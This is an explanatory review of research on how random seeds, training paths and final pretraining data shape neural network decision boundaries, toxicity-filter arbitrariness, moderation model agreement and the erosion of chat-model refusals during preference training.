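ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Different convolutional designs had very similar boundaries, while the transformer and the MLP-Mixer differed from them and from each other. On the plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer consistently had a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked. The network's design therefore affected the boundary more than the seed did.

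A reproducibility score of 83.7 per cent means that the ResNet-18 runs disagreed on 16.3 per cent of the blends (D). Two classifiers with 95.3 per cent accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4 per cent of the test photographs, so the runs disagreed more often on the blends than they could have on the photographs. No camera produces these blends, but they are only mildly novel, since those near a corner of the plane are almost identical to a training image. The optimiser also affected reproducibility, which rose to 87.2 per cent for ResNet-18 with a variant of SGD designed to find weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

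### Width and the interpolation threshold

Wider convolutional networks, which have more filters in each layer, reproduced their decision boundaries more closely across training runs, and the widest network compared had the highest reproducibility score. This may seem odd, because a wider network has more weights and so can fit the same data in more ways.

Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with widths from 1 to 64 (the standard width). In one series they gave 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels. Very narrow networks could not fit these labels and had simple boundaries that hardly varied between runs. At a width of about 10, the network had just enough capacity to fit nearly every training label, including the wrong ones. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, test error peaked and the planes broke up into many small regions that differed from run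 to run. Beyond the threshold, the boundaries became smooth and reproducible again.

A network can fit the wrong labels without producing the fragments. Wide networks did so, placing each mislabelled image well inside a smooth region of its own, whereas at the threshold such images lay right beside a boundary. A network at the threshold has little spare capacity, so it can fit the last few labels only by bending its boundary sharply between training images. A wide network can fit them in many ways, and training tends to produce a smooth fit.

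Linear models partly explain that choice. Their training ends at the fitting weights closest to the start, so starting near zero leads to small weights and gentle changes in output. But a linear model exactly at the threshold has only one fit, which every seed would reach, so the variation between seeds there must come from the many separate minima of a real network. The path's effect on the result therefore depends on how consistently training selects among the possible solutions, as well as on how many there are.

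Training with correct labels produced a much weaker version of the same pattern, with a small peak in fragmentation at a width of about 7. These networks are small by current standards, and the 2022 result is best read as a finding about standard image recipes. A 2026 result from Das and colleagues is consistent with that reading, since the well-tuned recipe they tested also removed the effect of starting weight size on accuracy.

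### Learning images in the same order

Runs can also resemble each other during training. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of a larger convolutional network on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. After each pass through the data, they recorded the share of copies that classified each image correctly.

The share of copies that classified an image correctly was mostly near 0 or near 1. If the copies had learned independently, most images would have had a share close to the average accuracy. After the first few passes, nearly all the copies recognised the same small group of images and failed on the rest. As training went on, images moved from the group that every copy got wrong to the group that every copy got right, and a copy that had learned an image rarely got it wrong later. Networks trained on different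 random portions of the same collection learned a shared set of test images in almost the same order. More powerful designs first learned the images that weaker ones had learned, then learned others.

This is strong evidence for both kinds of consistency that Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish, at least on familiar images. Hacohen and colleagues found the pattern in every real data set they tried, including one of programming questions, but not when they trained on purpose-built artificial images or on real images with shuffled labels. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned real images in a different order from the networks. The shared order therefore seems to come from the match between neural networks and natural data, and it may not appear with other kinds of data.

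### Lucky seeds

Even so, some runs score higher than others on a test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan examined whether the higher-scoring runs are really better. He trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the highest-scoring run beat the lowest-scoring by 1.4 percentage points.

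Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the top run on the first half was below average on the second. He estimates that true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, has a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs, so most of the observed spread came from the finite test set. When training lasted only four passes through the data, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, and a run that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

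Fully trained networks' errors on different images were also nearly independent. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 per cent of runs and another by 60.7 per cent. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. If the runs had fallen into groups with different rules, as the BERT classifiers did, many errors would have occurred together. Jordan's result is therefore evidence against such groups on ordinary photographs. It also refines the finding of Hacohen and colleagues, since the runs agree on most images but each run's answer on a disputed image resembles a separate toss of a biased coin.

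Two fully trained runs with different seeds had nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on 5.19 per cent of test images. When Jordan used the same seed for both runs but multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001, they disagreed on 5.14 per cent. Even with a fixed seed, almost any tiny disturbance early in training changes about as many of a classifier's individual answers as changing the seed does.

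The rate of disagreement is close to the error rate, and a theorem by Jiang and colleagues (2021), which Jordan re-proves, explains why. Take a task with two classes, cat and dog, and all the images that a share q of runs label "cat". Suppose that a share q of these images really are cats, a property known as calibration. Then a run is wrong with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

where the first term covers dogs labelled "cat" and the second covers cats labelled "dog". Two runs disagree when one says "cat" and the other "dog", which also has probability 2q(1 − q). So as long as calibration holds, a developer can estimate the error rate from disagreement alone, without any correct labels.

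### Training compared with random sampling

If the path hardly matters, some general property of networks and data must determine where training ends. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, propose that it is the share of possible weight settings that produce each classifier. They compare two probabilities for a classifier f and training data S:

- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that training from random starting weights, continued until there are no errors on S, ends with f.
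- P_B(f | S) is the probability that weights drawn at random compute f, given that they make no errors on S.

The second probability comes from drawing complete sets of weights at random, without any training, and keeping only those that fit the training data. The B stands for Bayesian, because Bayes' rule would update a prior belief about the weights in the same way. If the two probabilities match, an observer can predict where training tends to end without following its steps, as low path dependence requires.

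In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They counted two networks as the same classifier if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 possible classifiers. They estimated P_SGD by training a million networks and counting how often each pattern of labels occurred. Randomly drawn networks would almost never fit the 10,000 training images, so they estimated P_B from a million samples of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

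The same few tens of patterns accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both training and random sampling. A pattern's two probabilities were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Patterns found in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the randomly sampled ones. Average error was also similar, at 1.88 per cent for training and 1.61 per cent for sampling. The two methods also roughly matched with other optimisers, and on pictures of clothing and film reviews.

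The test covers only tasks with two classes and at most 100 test inputs, since doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. It also relies on an approximation for the random samples. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, the match became much weaker. Patterns found by both methods still covered 99.3 per cent of the random samples, but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. They suggest that the two probabilities agree when a few classifiers occupy far more of the weight space than all others, and that noisy labels reduce this imbalance.

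Even a perfect match between the two probabilities would not make individual runs agree. In the two-feature model, suppose we draw both weights from the same bell curve around zero and keep only the draws that add up to 1. Gradient descent starting from weights drawn from that curve produces the same distribution of classifiers, because the difference between the two starting weights is independent of their sum, and training preserves that difference. The two probabilities are then equal, but two runs disagree about the frozen program half the time. The theory predicts agreement only where the data and the network's design make one classifier much more probable than the others, and Mingard and colleagues tested this on inputs from the same source as the training data.

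### Guessing the weights

A more direct test replaces gradient descent with guessing, drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues (2022) used such experiments to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more space than those that generalise badly. If so, any method that finds a fit would probably find one that generalises well.

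Later results have narrowed this claim. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guessed networks generalised worse than trained ones, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. Peleg and Hein's tests used two classes and at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the data. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from physics to estimate the volumes on much larger training sets, and found support for the hypothesis.

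Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations it has already visited often, so it can reach combinations too rare to find by random guessing. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network of about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

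| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grew, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 to 14 points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. For a deeper network on digits, however, the gap shrank to 8 points at 300 images and then rose to 13 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the design of the network matters more as data accumulate. But their largest training set had only 600 images, and their networks restricted weights to two values, which ordinary networks do not.

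Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, guessing generalises worse as the model becomes wider and better as it becomes deeper. As of 2026, the claim of Mingard and colleagues holds approximately for some networks with plenty of data, but fails as a general account of training. Training data constrain a classifier least on novel inputs, so if the optimiser has most influence where data are scarce, its influence on those inputs could remain large even after it has faded on familiar images. None of the guessing experiments tested this.

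### Convergent representations

Huh and colleagues made a broader argument in 2024, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that models' representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode their inputs, become more alike as the models grow and learn from more varied data. They checked whether inputs that one model encodes as similar are also similar in another, and compared image models with text models in the same way. They argue that because all the data reflect the same underlying reality, capable models have fewer good ways to encode it.

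*Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi, Stapleton and co-workers, 2025) provides small-scale evidence for part of this idea. It compares two paths to the same ability. In steady learning, performance on training and test data improves together. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only after much longer training. The researchers induced both on three tasks: modular addition, classifying handwritten digits and recognising the phases of a simple model of a magnet. Both paths led to the same features. In the magnet task, for instance, the networks learned to calculate the energy of a configuration. But how efficiently they encoded these features differed by up to a factor of ten.

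Mutlu's 2026 digit experiment gives less support, because he concluded that the networks converged in behaviour without converging in their representations. Both studies used small networks, so neither can settle a hypothesis about what happens with scale. Language models pretrained from different seeds provide a closer test.

Even if models shared representations, their decision boundaries could still differ. The 100 BERT classifiers all began fine-tuning with identical representations but still diverged widely on HANS. Two models may encode the same features but weight them differently when classifying inputs as harmful.

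### Images unlike the training data

Two of the groups also tested their networks on less familiar images, and both found that the runs became less alike. Hacohen and colleagues gave their 27 ImageNet networks four sets of pictures and measured, for each picture, the share of networks that chose the most common label. Agreement was highest on ordinary ImageNet test images, lower on photographs of indoor scenes from another collection and on computer-generated images, and lowest on random pixels. Agreement always exceeded what random labelling would give, but they found the decline regular enough to suggest using disagreement to detect novel inputs.

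Jordan trained another network 1,000 times on ImageNet and estimated the true standard deviation of accuracy on five test sets:

| Test images | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renderings | 0.181 points |
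| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

In every batch of 50 runs, about one pair would differ in accuracy on drawings by more than a percentage point. Such gaps are far smaller than those on HANS, but they reflect real differences between the networks, since Jordan had removed the noise that comes from finite test sets. Runs that did well on drawings tended to do somewhat better on the renderings, many of which look like sketches, but no better on ObjectNet, so a seed that helped with one kind of novel input did not necessarily help with others.

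Jordan links the pattern to an analysis of a simple linear classifier by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). They found that starting weights affect the classifier's output more on inputs outside the range of the training data, because training leaves some directions in the space of weights unchanged. The difference w1 − w2 in the two-feature model is one such direction, and it affects the output only when the two features conflict.

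The link between disagreement and error can also fail on novel inputs. It depends on calibration, which researchers have observed on data from the training source. On the passive sentences in HANS, the BERT runs agreed almost completely, but nearly all their answers were wrong. If a developer retrains a harmfulness filter and finds little disagreement between runs on ordinary traffic, the error rate there is probably low. On an unfamiliar kind of request, low disagreement might mean only that every run makes the same mistake. Low disagreement on ordinary traffic also does not show whether the runs would agree on unfamiliar requests.

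## A toxicity classifier retrained forty times

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same examples, changing only the random seed. About a third of test statements received conflicting labels depending on the seed.

Gomez and colleagues wanted a filter that a company might use, so they compared eight popular toxicity models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The most accurate was a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with about 355 million weights. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about social groups. Most of the toxic statements in ToxiGen contain no slurs or swearwords. Gomez and colleagues used this model as their reference. For their own runs, they fine-tuned the same base model on 4,601 ToxiGen statements,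 in ten passes through the data. The seed set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples, as in the BERT experiment of McCoy and colleagues.

They also fine-tuned a smaller RoBERTa 20 times on 100,000 online comments published by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to check that the result did not depend on one model or dataset.

### The Rashomon set

If some runs were simply worse than others, conflicts between them would be unsurprising. Gomez and colleagues therefore kept only runs that were about as good as the reference model or better. The set of all such models is known as the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In their definition it contains every model h of the chosen design for which

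Err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) · Err(h_ref),

where Err is the share of training examples that a model labels wrongly, h_ref is the reference model and ε is a tolerance. They chose ε with a statistical method that takes account of the size of the data set, and arrived at 0.016. The reference model mislabelled 4.0 per cent of its training statements, so a run could mislabel at most about 4.06 per cent. Of the 40 runs, 35 met this limit. In the Jigsaw series, with a tolerance of 0.002, 16 of 20 did.

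Accuracy on fresh ToxiGen statements ranged from 83.4 to 86.8 per cent across the 40 runs. Some of this spread is probably noise, because the test set was small enough that the reference model's score had a margin of error of 2.6 points either way.

Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a large network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls a sample like these 35 runs an empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only models that the chosen training procedures can produce. Rerunning the last stage of training with new seeds cannot reveal conflicts that would have come from a different pretraining run.

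### Arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement

Gomez and colleagues used two measures of conflict. Arbitrariness is the share of posts on which at least two runs give different labels. For n posts x1 to xn,

A = (1/n) · Σ 1[some two runs label xi differently],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs that differ on a given post x. With M runs h1 to hM,

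PD(x) = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σ 1[hi(x) ≠ hj(x)],

where the sum covers every ordered pair of runs. If k of the M runs dissent from the rest, this comes to 2k(M − k)/(M(M − 1)). Averaged over all posts, it is the disagreement D between two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs.

If 34 of 35 runs pass a post and one flags it, the post counts as much toward arbitrariness as one that splits the runs 18 to 17. Its pairwise disagreement, however, is 2 × 1 × 34/(35 × 34) = 2/35, or about 5.7 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the 18–17 split.

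Arbitrariness can only grow as runs are added, because once two runs conflict on a post, later runs cannot undo the conflict. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of flagging a post, the chance that the runs conflict is 2 per cent with two runs, 30 per cent with 35 and 63 per cent with 100. The expected pairwise disagreement is 2 per cent however many runs there are. When Gomez and colleagues put the five rejected runs back, arbitrariness rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points on each of their four main test collections, though the lower quality of those runs may also have contributed.

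The growth can level off early. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that closely related measures settled after a few models on an employment data set, provided the models differed in both their training data and their parameters. Even so, it is safer to compare the arbitrariness of two filters only over the same number of runs.

### Conflicts by collection and target group

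Gomez and colleagues tested the runs on fresh ToxiGen statements and on three other collections, including DynaHate and Social Bias Frames. People wrote many of the DynaHate statements to fool classifiers. Social Bias Frames, like ToxiGen, contains mostly implicit toxicity.

| Test collection | ToxiGen-trained: pairwise disagreement | ToxiGen-trained: arbitrariness | Jigsaw-trained: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw-trained: arbitrariness |
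|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateExplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

The 35 ToxiGen-trained runs gave conflicting labels to 34 per cent of statements, but most of these splits were lopsided. Gomez and colleagues calculate that about 14 per cent of runs, or roughly five of the 35, were in the minority on contested statements. Retraining the filter once would change the labels of about one statement in twelve. The Jigsaw-trained runs look much more consistent when measured by arbitrariness than by pairwise disagreement, partly because there were only 16 of them.

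The ToxiGen-trained runs disagreed only slightly more on the three unfamiliar collections than on ToxiGen. The contrast was clearer on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which were part of the Jigsaw training data. With no runs discarded, the Jigsaw-trained runs disagreed on 1.3 per cent of these comments. The ToxiGen-trained runs, which had not trained on them, disagreed on 6.3 per cent. Both series were tested on the same comments, so the comments' difficulty alone cannot explain the gap, but the series also differed in model size and amount of training data.

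On unfamiliar collections, errors increased much more than disagreement. The reference model was 83 per cent accurate on ToxiGen but only 58 per cent on DynaHate, 64 on Social Bias Frames and 68 on HateExplain. The retrained runs disagreed with each other on only 8 per cent of DynaHate. If each was about as accurate as the reference model, it mislabelled some 40 per cent of that collection, and any two runs must have shared most of their mistakes. Some of these mistakes may reflect differences in what the collections count as toxic. Even so, a developer who used disagreement to estimate the error rate, as the theorem of Jiang and colleagues allows under calibration, would have greatly underestimated it.

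Conflicting labels were more common for some target groups than for others. Gomez and colleagues report them for 38 per cent of statements about race, compared with 20 per cent of misogynistic or misandrist ones. The size of the gap depends on the model and the groups. Among the ToxiGen-trained runs, about 35 per cent of anti-LGBTQ statements and 30 per cent of misogynistic or misandrist ones received conflicting labels. Among the Jigsaw-trained runs, racist statements had more than twice the arbitrariness of misogynistic or misandrist ones.

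### Posts on which people agree

Some of these conflicts might arise because the posts are hard for people to judge too. To check this, Gomez and colleagues used two collections, the Wikipedia comments and Measuring Hate Speech, in which several people had labelled each post. They called a post clear if all its annotators had given it the same label and unclear otherwise.

The runs disagreed more often on posts that the annotators had disagreed about, even though the training data did not show which posts those were. But the runs also disagreed on many posts that every annotator had labelled the same way. A unanimous label is a good candidate for the right answer, so some runs were probably wrong on these posts, and the seed determined which.

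The comparison is more convincing for the Wikipedia comments, which had between 8 and 46 annotators each. Posts in Measuring Hate Speech had between 1 and 815, and a post with only one annotator automatically counts as clear under this definition. A few of the conflicts on "clear" posts in that dataset may therefore involve posts that a second annotator would have labelled differently.

### Whether the decisions are legally arbitrary

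Gomez and colleagues argue that decisions of this kind violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 permits a restriction on expression only if the law provides for it and it is necessary. They compare the filter to a judge who flips a coin to decide whether a post stays up. Such a judge would violate fair procedure even when the verdict was correct, because it did not follow from a rule. The person who wrote the post cannot challenge the decision on these grounds either, because examining one model does not show which of its decisions would change with another seed. Gomez and colleagues also regard the differences between target groups as discrimination, because some groups receive less consistent protection from toxic speech.

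The coin is a poor comparison in two respects. The runs split very unevenly on most contested posts, and a deployed filter normally gives the same post the same label every time. The random choice happens once, when the developer keeps one run and discards the others. Gomez and colleagues also describe choosing a model as a lottery, which is closer to what happens. A person whose harmless post is removed has still lost it only because of a random seed, and Gomez and colleagues argue that this harm is no smaller if the same seed prevented a mistake about somebody else.

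A second difficulty is that the treaty binds states rather than companies. Gomez and colleagues accept this, but argue that its principles apply to platforms indirectly through laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act.

Human moderation also involves chance, since the outcome can depend on which moderator sees a post, especially when the rule is vaguely worded. Gomez and colleagues reply that a human judge interprets a rule and can give reasons, whereas the conflicts between their training runs do not come from different interpretations. They also hold that the randomness itself is the violation, even if it affects few posts. Taken literally, that would make it a violation to use a filter whose random seed decided the outcome for one post in a million, and probably to use any trained classifier. In practice they do not go that far. They call for developers to disclose and explain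 arbitrary decisions and for more human review of some kinds of content, which makes most sense if the rate of conflict matters.

### Votes, abstention and choosing among models

One remedy is to use the majority label from several runs, a method Black, Leino and Fredrikson proposed in 2022 as selective ensembles. If each run independently has a 14 per cent chance of giving a post the minority label, two single runs will label it differently 24 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 runs gives the minority label only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so two separately trained ensembles would almost always give the post the same label.

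Voting does little to improve consistency on posts that split the runs almost evenly. If the chance of the minority label is 45 per cent, two ensembles of 11 still disagree 46 per cent of the time, compared with just under 50 for two single runs. A selective ensemble therefore abstains when the vote is too close. Because a platform must either keep a post up or take it down, abstention in practice means sending the post to a human moderator. If moderators reviewed every post on which a single run disagreed with the rest, they would review a third of the statements in this experiment, so the platform has to accept some disagreement. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes that auditors measure a decision's consistency by the margin of such a vote.

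A vote cannot correct mistakes that most runs share. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) instead uses labelled data to resolve some disagreements between models. The method corrects training examples whose labels no good model can predict, since these can make the models' predictions vary widely on similar inputs. It also uses a separate validation set to find and correct models that are biased in the region around a test input. Finally, where pairs of models disagree in such a region, it adjusts their predictions to make them less biased. A developer can then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions, instead of running many models on every input. The method needs reliable labels for similar inputs, and these labels are scarce for new kinds of post.

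Coston and colleagues proposed in 2021 that when many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose a fairer one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which concerns predictions of reoffending, notes that a model drawn at random from the Rashomon set may discriminate far more than the least discriminatory model in it. A developer who keeps the first run that reaches the target accuracy is making such a draw. D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate runs relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees, which suggests that developers of language models can also choose a fairer model.

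The developer would have to confirm the chosen run's advantage on fresh data, because some runs will by luck look fairer on any one test set, just as Jordan's best-scoring runs looked more accurate. Choosing a run for its fairness also answers only part of the legal complaint, because it gives a reason for using one model rather than another but doesn't give the author of a removed post a reason for the removal.

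### Differences between current moderation systems

The models in this experiment are small and old by the standards of 2026. More recent studies mostly compare finished systems from different developers. These systems differ in data, design and intended policy as well as in training path, so comparing them cannot show how much changing only the seed would affect a classifier's behaviour.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups to seven systems, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They provided no definition of hate speech, to see what each system would treat as hateful by default. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking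 "woke people", the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. If the systems use their scales differently, these gaps overstate the practical differences, since a platform could set a separate threshold for each system.

Sentences that combine a slur with praise are more informative because they can show whether a classifier treats slurs as harmful in any context or judges by overall sentiment. Both rules give the same result on most hateful text. According to the researchers' own institution, the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in praise, while other systems seemed to prioritise sentiment.

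Systems from a single company can differ too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4 per cent of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. Some of this difference may be deliberate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single chat model's refusals can also vary with the seed used to generate a reply, though this seed takes effect after training.

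### Models that read a written policy

A growing number of moderation models take a policy written in ordinary language as input and judge each text against it. *LPG* (2026) attributes this to platforms' rules changing faster than developers can retrain a classifier. Written rules could also reduce the effect of the training path. For example, a rule permitting violent words in technical questions would settle the case of the frozen program without new training examples, if the model applied it.

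Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this approach on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave 12 general-purpose models short definitions of the categories, either alone or with general principles, detailed rules, or both. Detailed rules increased agreement between most pairs of models, while general principles alone had little effect and sometimes slightly reduced it. With the full policy, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, reached an agreement score of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as needing moderation. The score corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

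The two models also gave stable answers when the policy became more or less detailed. On randomly chosen posts, 95 per cent of Gemma 4's decisions to flag or pass, and 96 per cent of Qwen 3.5's, stayed the same at every level of detail. This stability is less impressive than it sounds because human reviewers judged only 2.7 per cent of these posts harmful, which is fewer than the 4 or 5 per cent whose label changed.

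When the models disagreed, they often cited different parts of the same policy. Bluesky's rule against rudeness exempts crude language that does not attack a person or group. On disputed posts, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 cited the exemption and passed the post. Two of the researchers judged which model's decision was better in each dispute, and their agreement was only fair. The toxicity runs, by contrast, conflicted on clear posts. The researchers' disagreement suggests that some of the variation that remains when a model is given detailed rules comes from ambiguity in the rules, although there were only two reviewers and they looked only at posts that Bluesky had moderated.

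When models were given past decisions as examples instead of rules, their results depended on which examples they received. Across ten models, 14 per cent of harmless random posts were wrongly flagged when the examples were typical of each category, 17 per cent when they were random, and 29 per cent when they were chosen for their similarity to the post under review.

Giving a classifier a new written policy does not erase the effects of its earlier training. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 4 on a fixed list of harms. It found 42 per cent of the harmful random posts with that list, and 50 per cent when Majumdar and colleagues replaced the list with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model they treat as its base, found 83 per cent with the same policy, and a larger share of its flags were correct. Llama Guard is also much smaller, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.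 *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will adapt to it. Its developers train on the same example under several policies and recompute the correct label each time, so that the model cannot succeed by memorising a fixed set of categories.

Detailed policies thus seem to bring models from different developers closer together, but none of these results shows whether such policies also reduce variation between seeds. Majumdar and colleagues did not retrain any model, and *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces another policy-reading model, reports only single runs. Measuring variation between seeds would require fine-tuning a policy-reading model many times, as Gomez and colleagues did with RoBERTa, using the same policy and posts in every run.

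## Refusing harmful requests and what a model was trained on last

A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests partway through a sequence of training stages, whereas a toxicity filter learns to label posts in one short stage of fine-tuning. Later stages unrelated to harm can undo some of what the chat model learned about refusing. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether how much is lost depends on the last text used in pretraining, before the model learned to refuse.

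### Six branches of one model

Lu and colleagues started from a partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. It had trained on about 49 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which language models divide text. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the earlier amount. Only the text in this final window differed between the branches:

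- ordinary web pages
- web pages chosen with a different quality filter, from a collection called DCLM
- normative text, such as published rules for AI models and discussions of how they should behave
- safety text, which consists of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- machine-written educational text

All six branches then went through the same two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained on 100,000 instructions with model answers. Some of these answers were refusals of harmful requests, so every branch learned to refuse from the same examples. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, DPO computes

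m = log(p(preferred) / p0(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p0(rejected)),

where p is the probability that the current model gives to an answer and p0 is the probability that the model gave to it at the start of the stage. Training increases m, so preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. The 60,000 pairs in this experiment rewarded helpfulness, and any loss of refusals was a side effect.

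### Refusal erosion and protection

A branch could refuse more harmful requests at the end because it refused more to begin with, or because DPO removed fewer of its refusals. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues define R_b(θ) as the share of prompts in test set b that model θ refuses. The refusal erosion of branch c is

E_b(c) = R_b(c after fine-tuning) − R_b(c after DPO),

and its protection is the erosion it avoids compared with the web branch:

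P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c).

A reply counted as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. This method could count an answer as a refusal just because it opened with an apology. However, it agreed with WildGuard, a classifier trained to judge the meaning of a reply, on 97 to 99 per cent of replies.

After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2 per cent, averaged over three test sets. DPO then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0, to about 57 and 64 per cent. The table shows this erosion in percentage points and includes a branch that went straight to fine-tuning without the final window.

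| Test prompts | No final window | Web text | Safety text | Protection from safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Extra pretraining on web text reduced the loss by 5.6 points, and safety text reduced it by a further 8.2. Lu and colleagues had removed test prompts that also occurred in the sources of the safety text. These made up about a fifth of BeaverTails and hardly any of the other two sets.

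Comparing the branches after fine-tuning would have given a developer little reason to expect this. The branches scored within about a point of each other on following instructions and on general ability, and none differed significantly from the safety branch in refusals. But small differences are hard to detect with three runs per branch. A joint test of all six branches gave an F value of 3.3, slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold of about 3.1, so the branches were probably close but not identical. The web branch's lead of 1.3 points is too small to explain an 8.2-point difference in what the branches lost.

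DCLM and mathematical text gave no protection. Normative text contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, but it helped only slightly on two test sets and hurt on the third, so copying refusal phrases from the final window cannot explain the result. The educational text is harder to explain because it gave clear protection on XSTest but little on AdvBench, and after DPO its branch did not differ significantly from the safety branch in overall refusals. Text about harm was the most reliable source of protection, but perhaps not the only one.

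### The same texts in opposite orders

The safety branch had trained on text that the web branch never saw, so the two differed in data as well as path. To separate these causes, Lu and colleagues ran an order control by training two more branches from the same starting weights. One trained on 500 million tokens of DCLM text and then 500 million tokens of safety text, and the other on the same two bodies of text in the opposite order. Both then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO as before.

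DCLM was a useful dataset to pair with the safety text because it is good-quality ordinary prose and had given no protection on its own. The table again shows erosion in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Test prompts | Safety text last | Safety text first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 | 19.0 |
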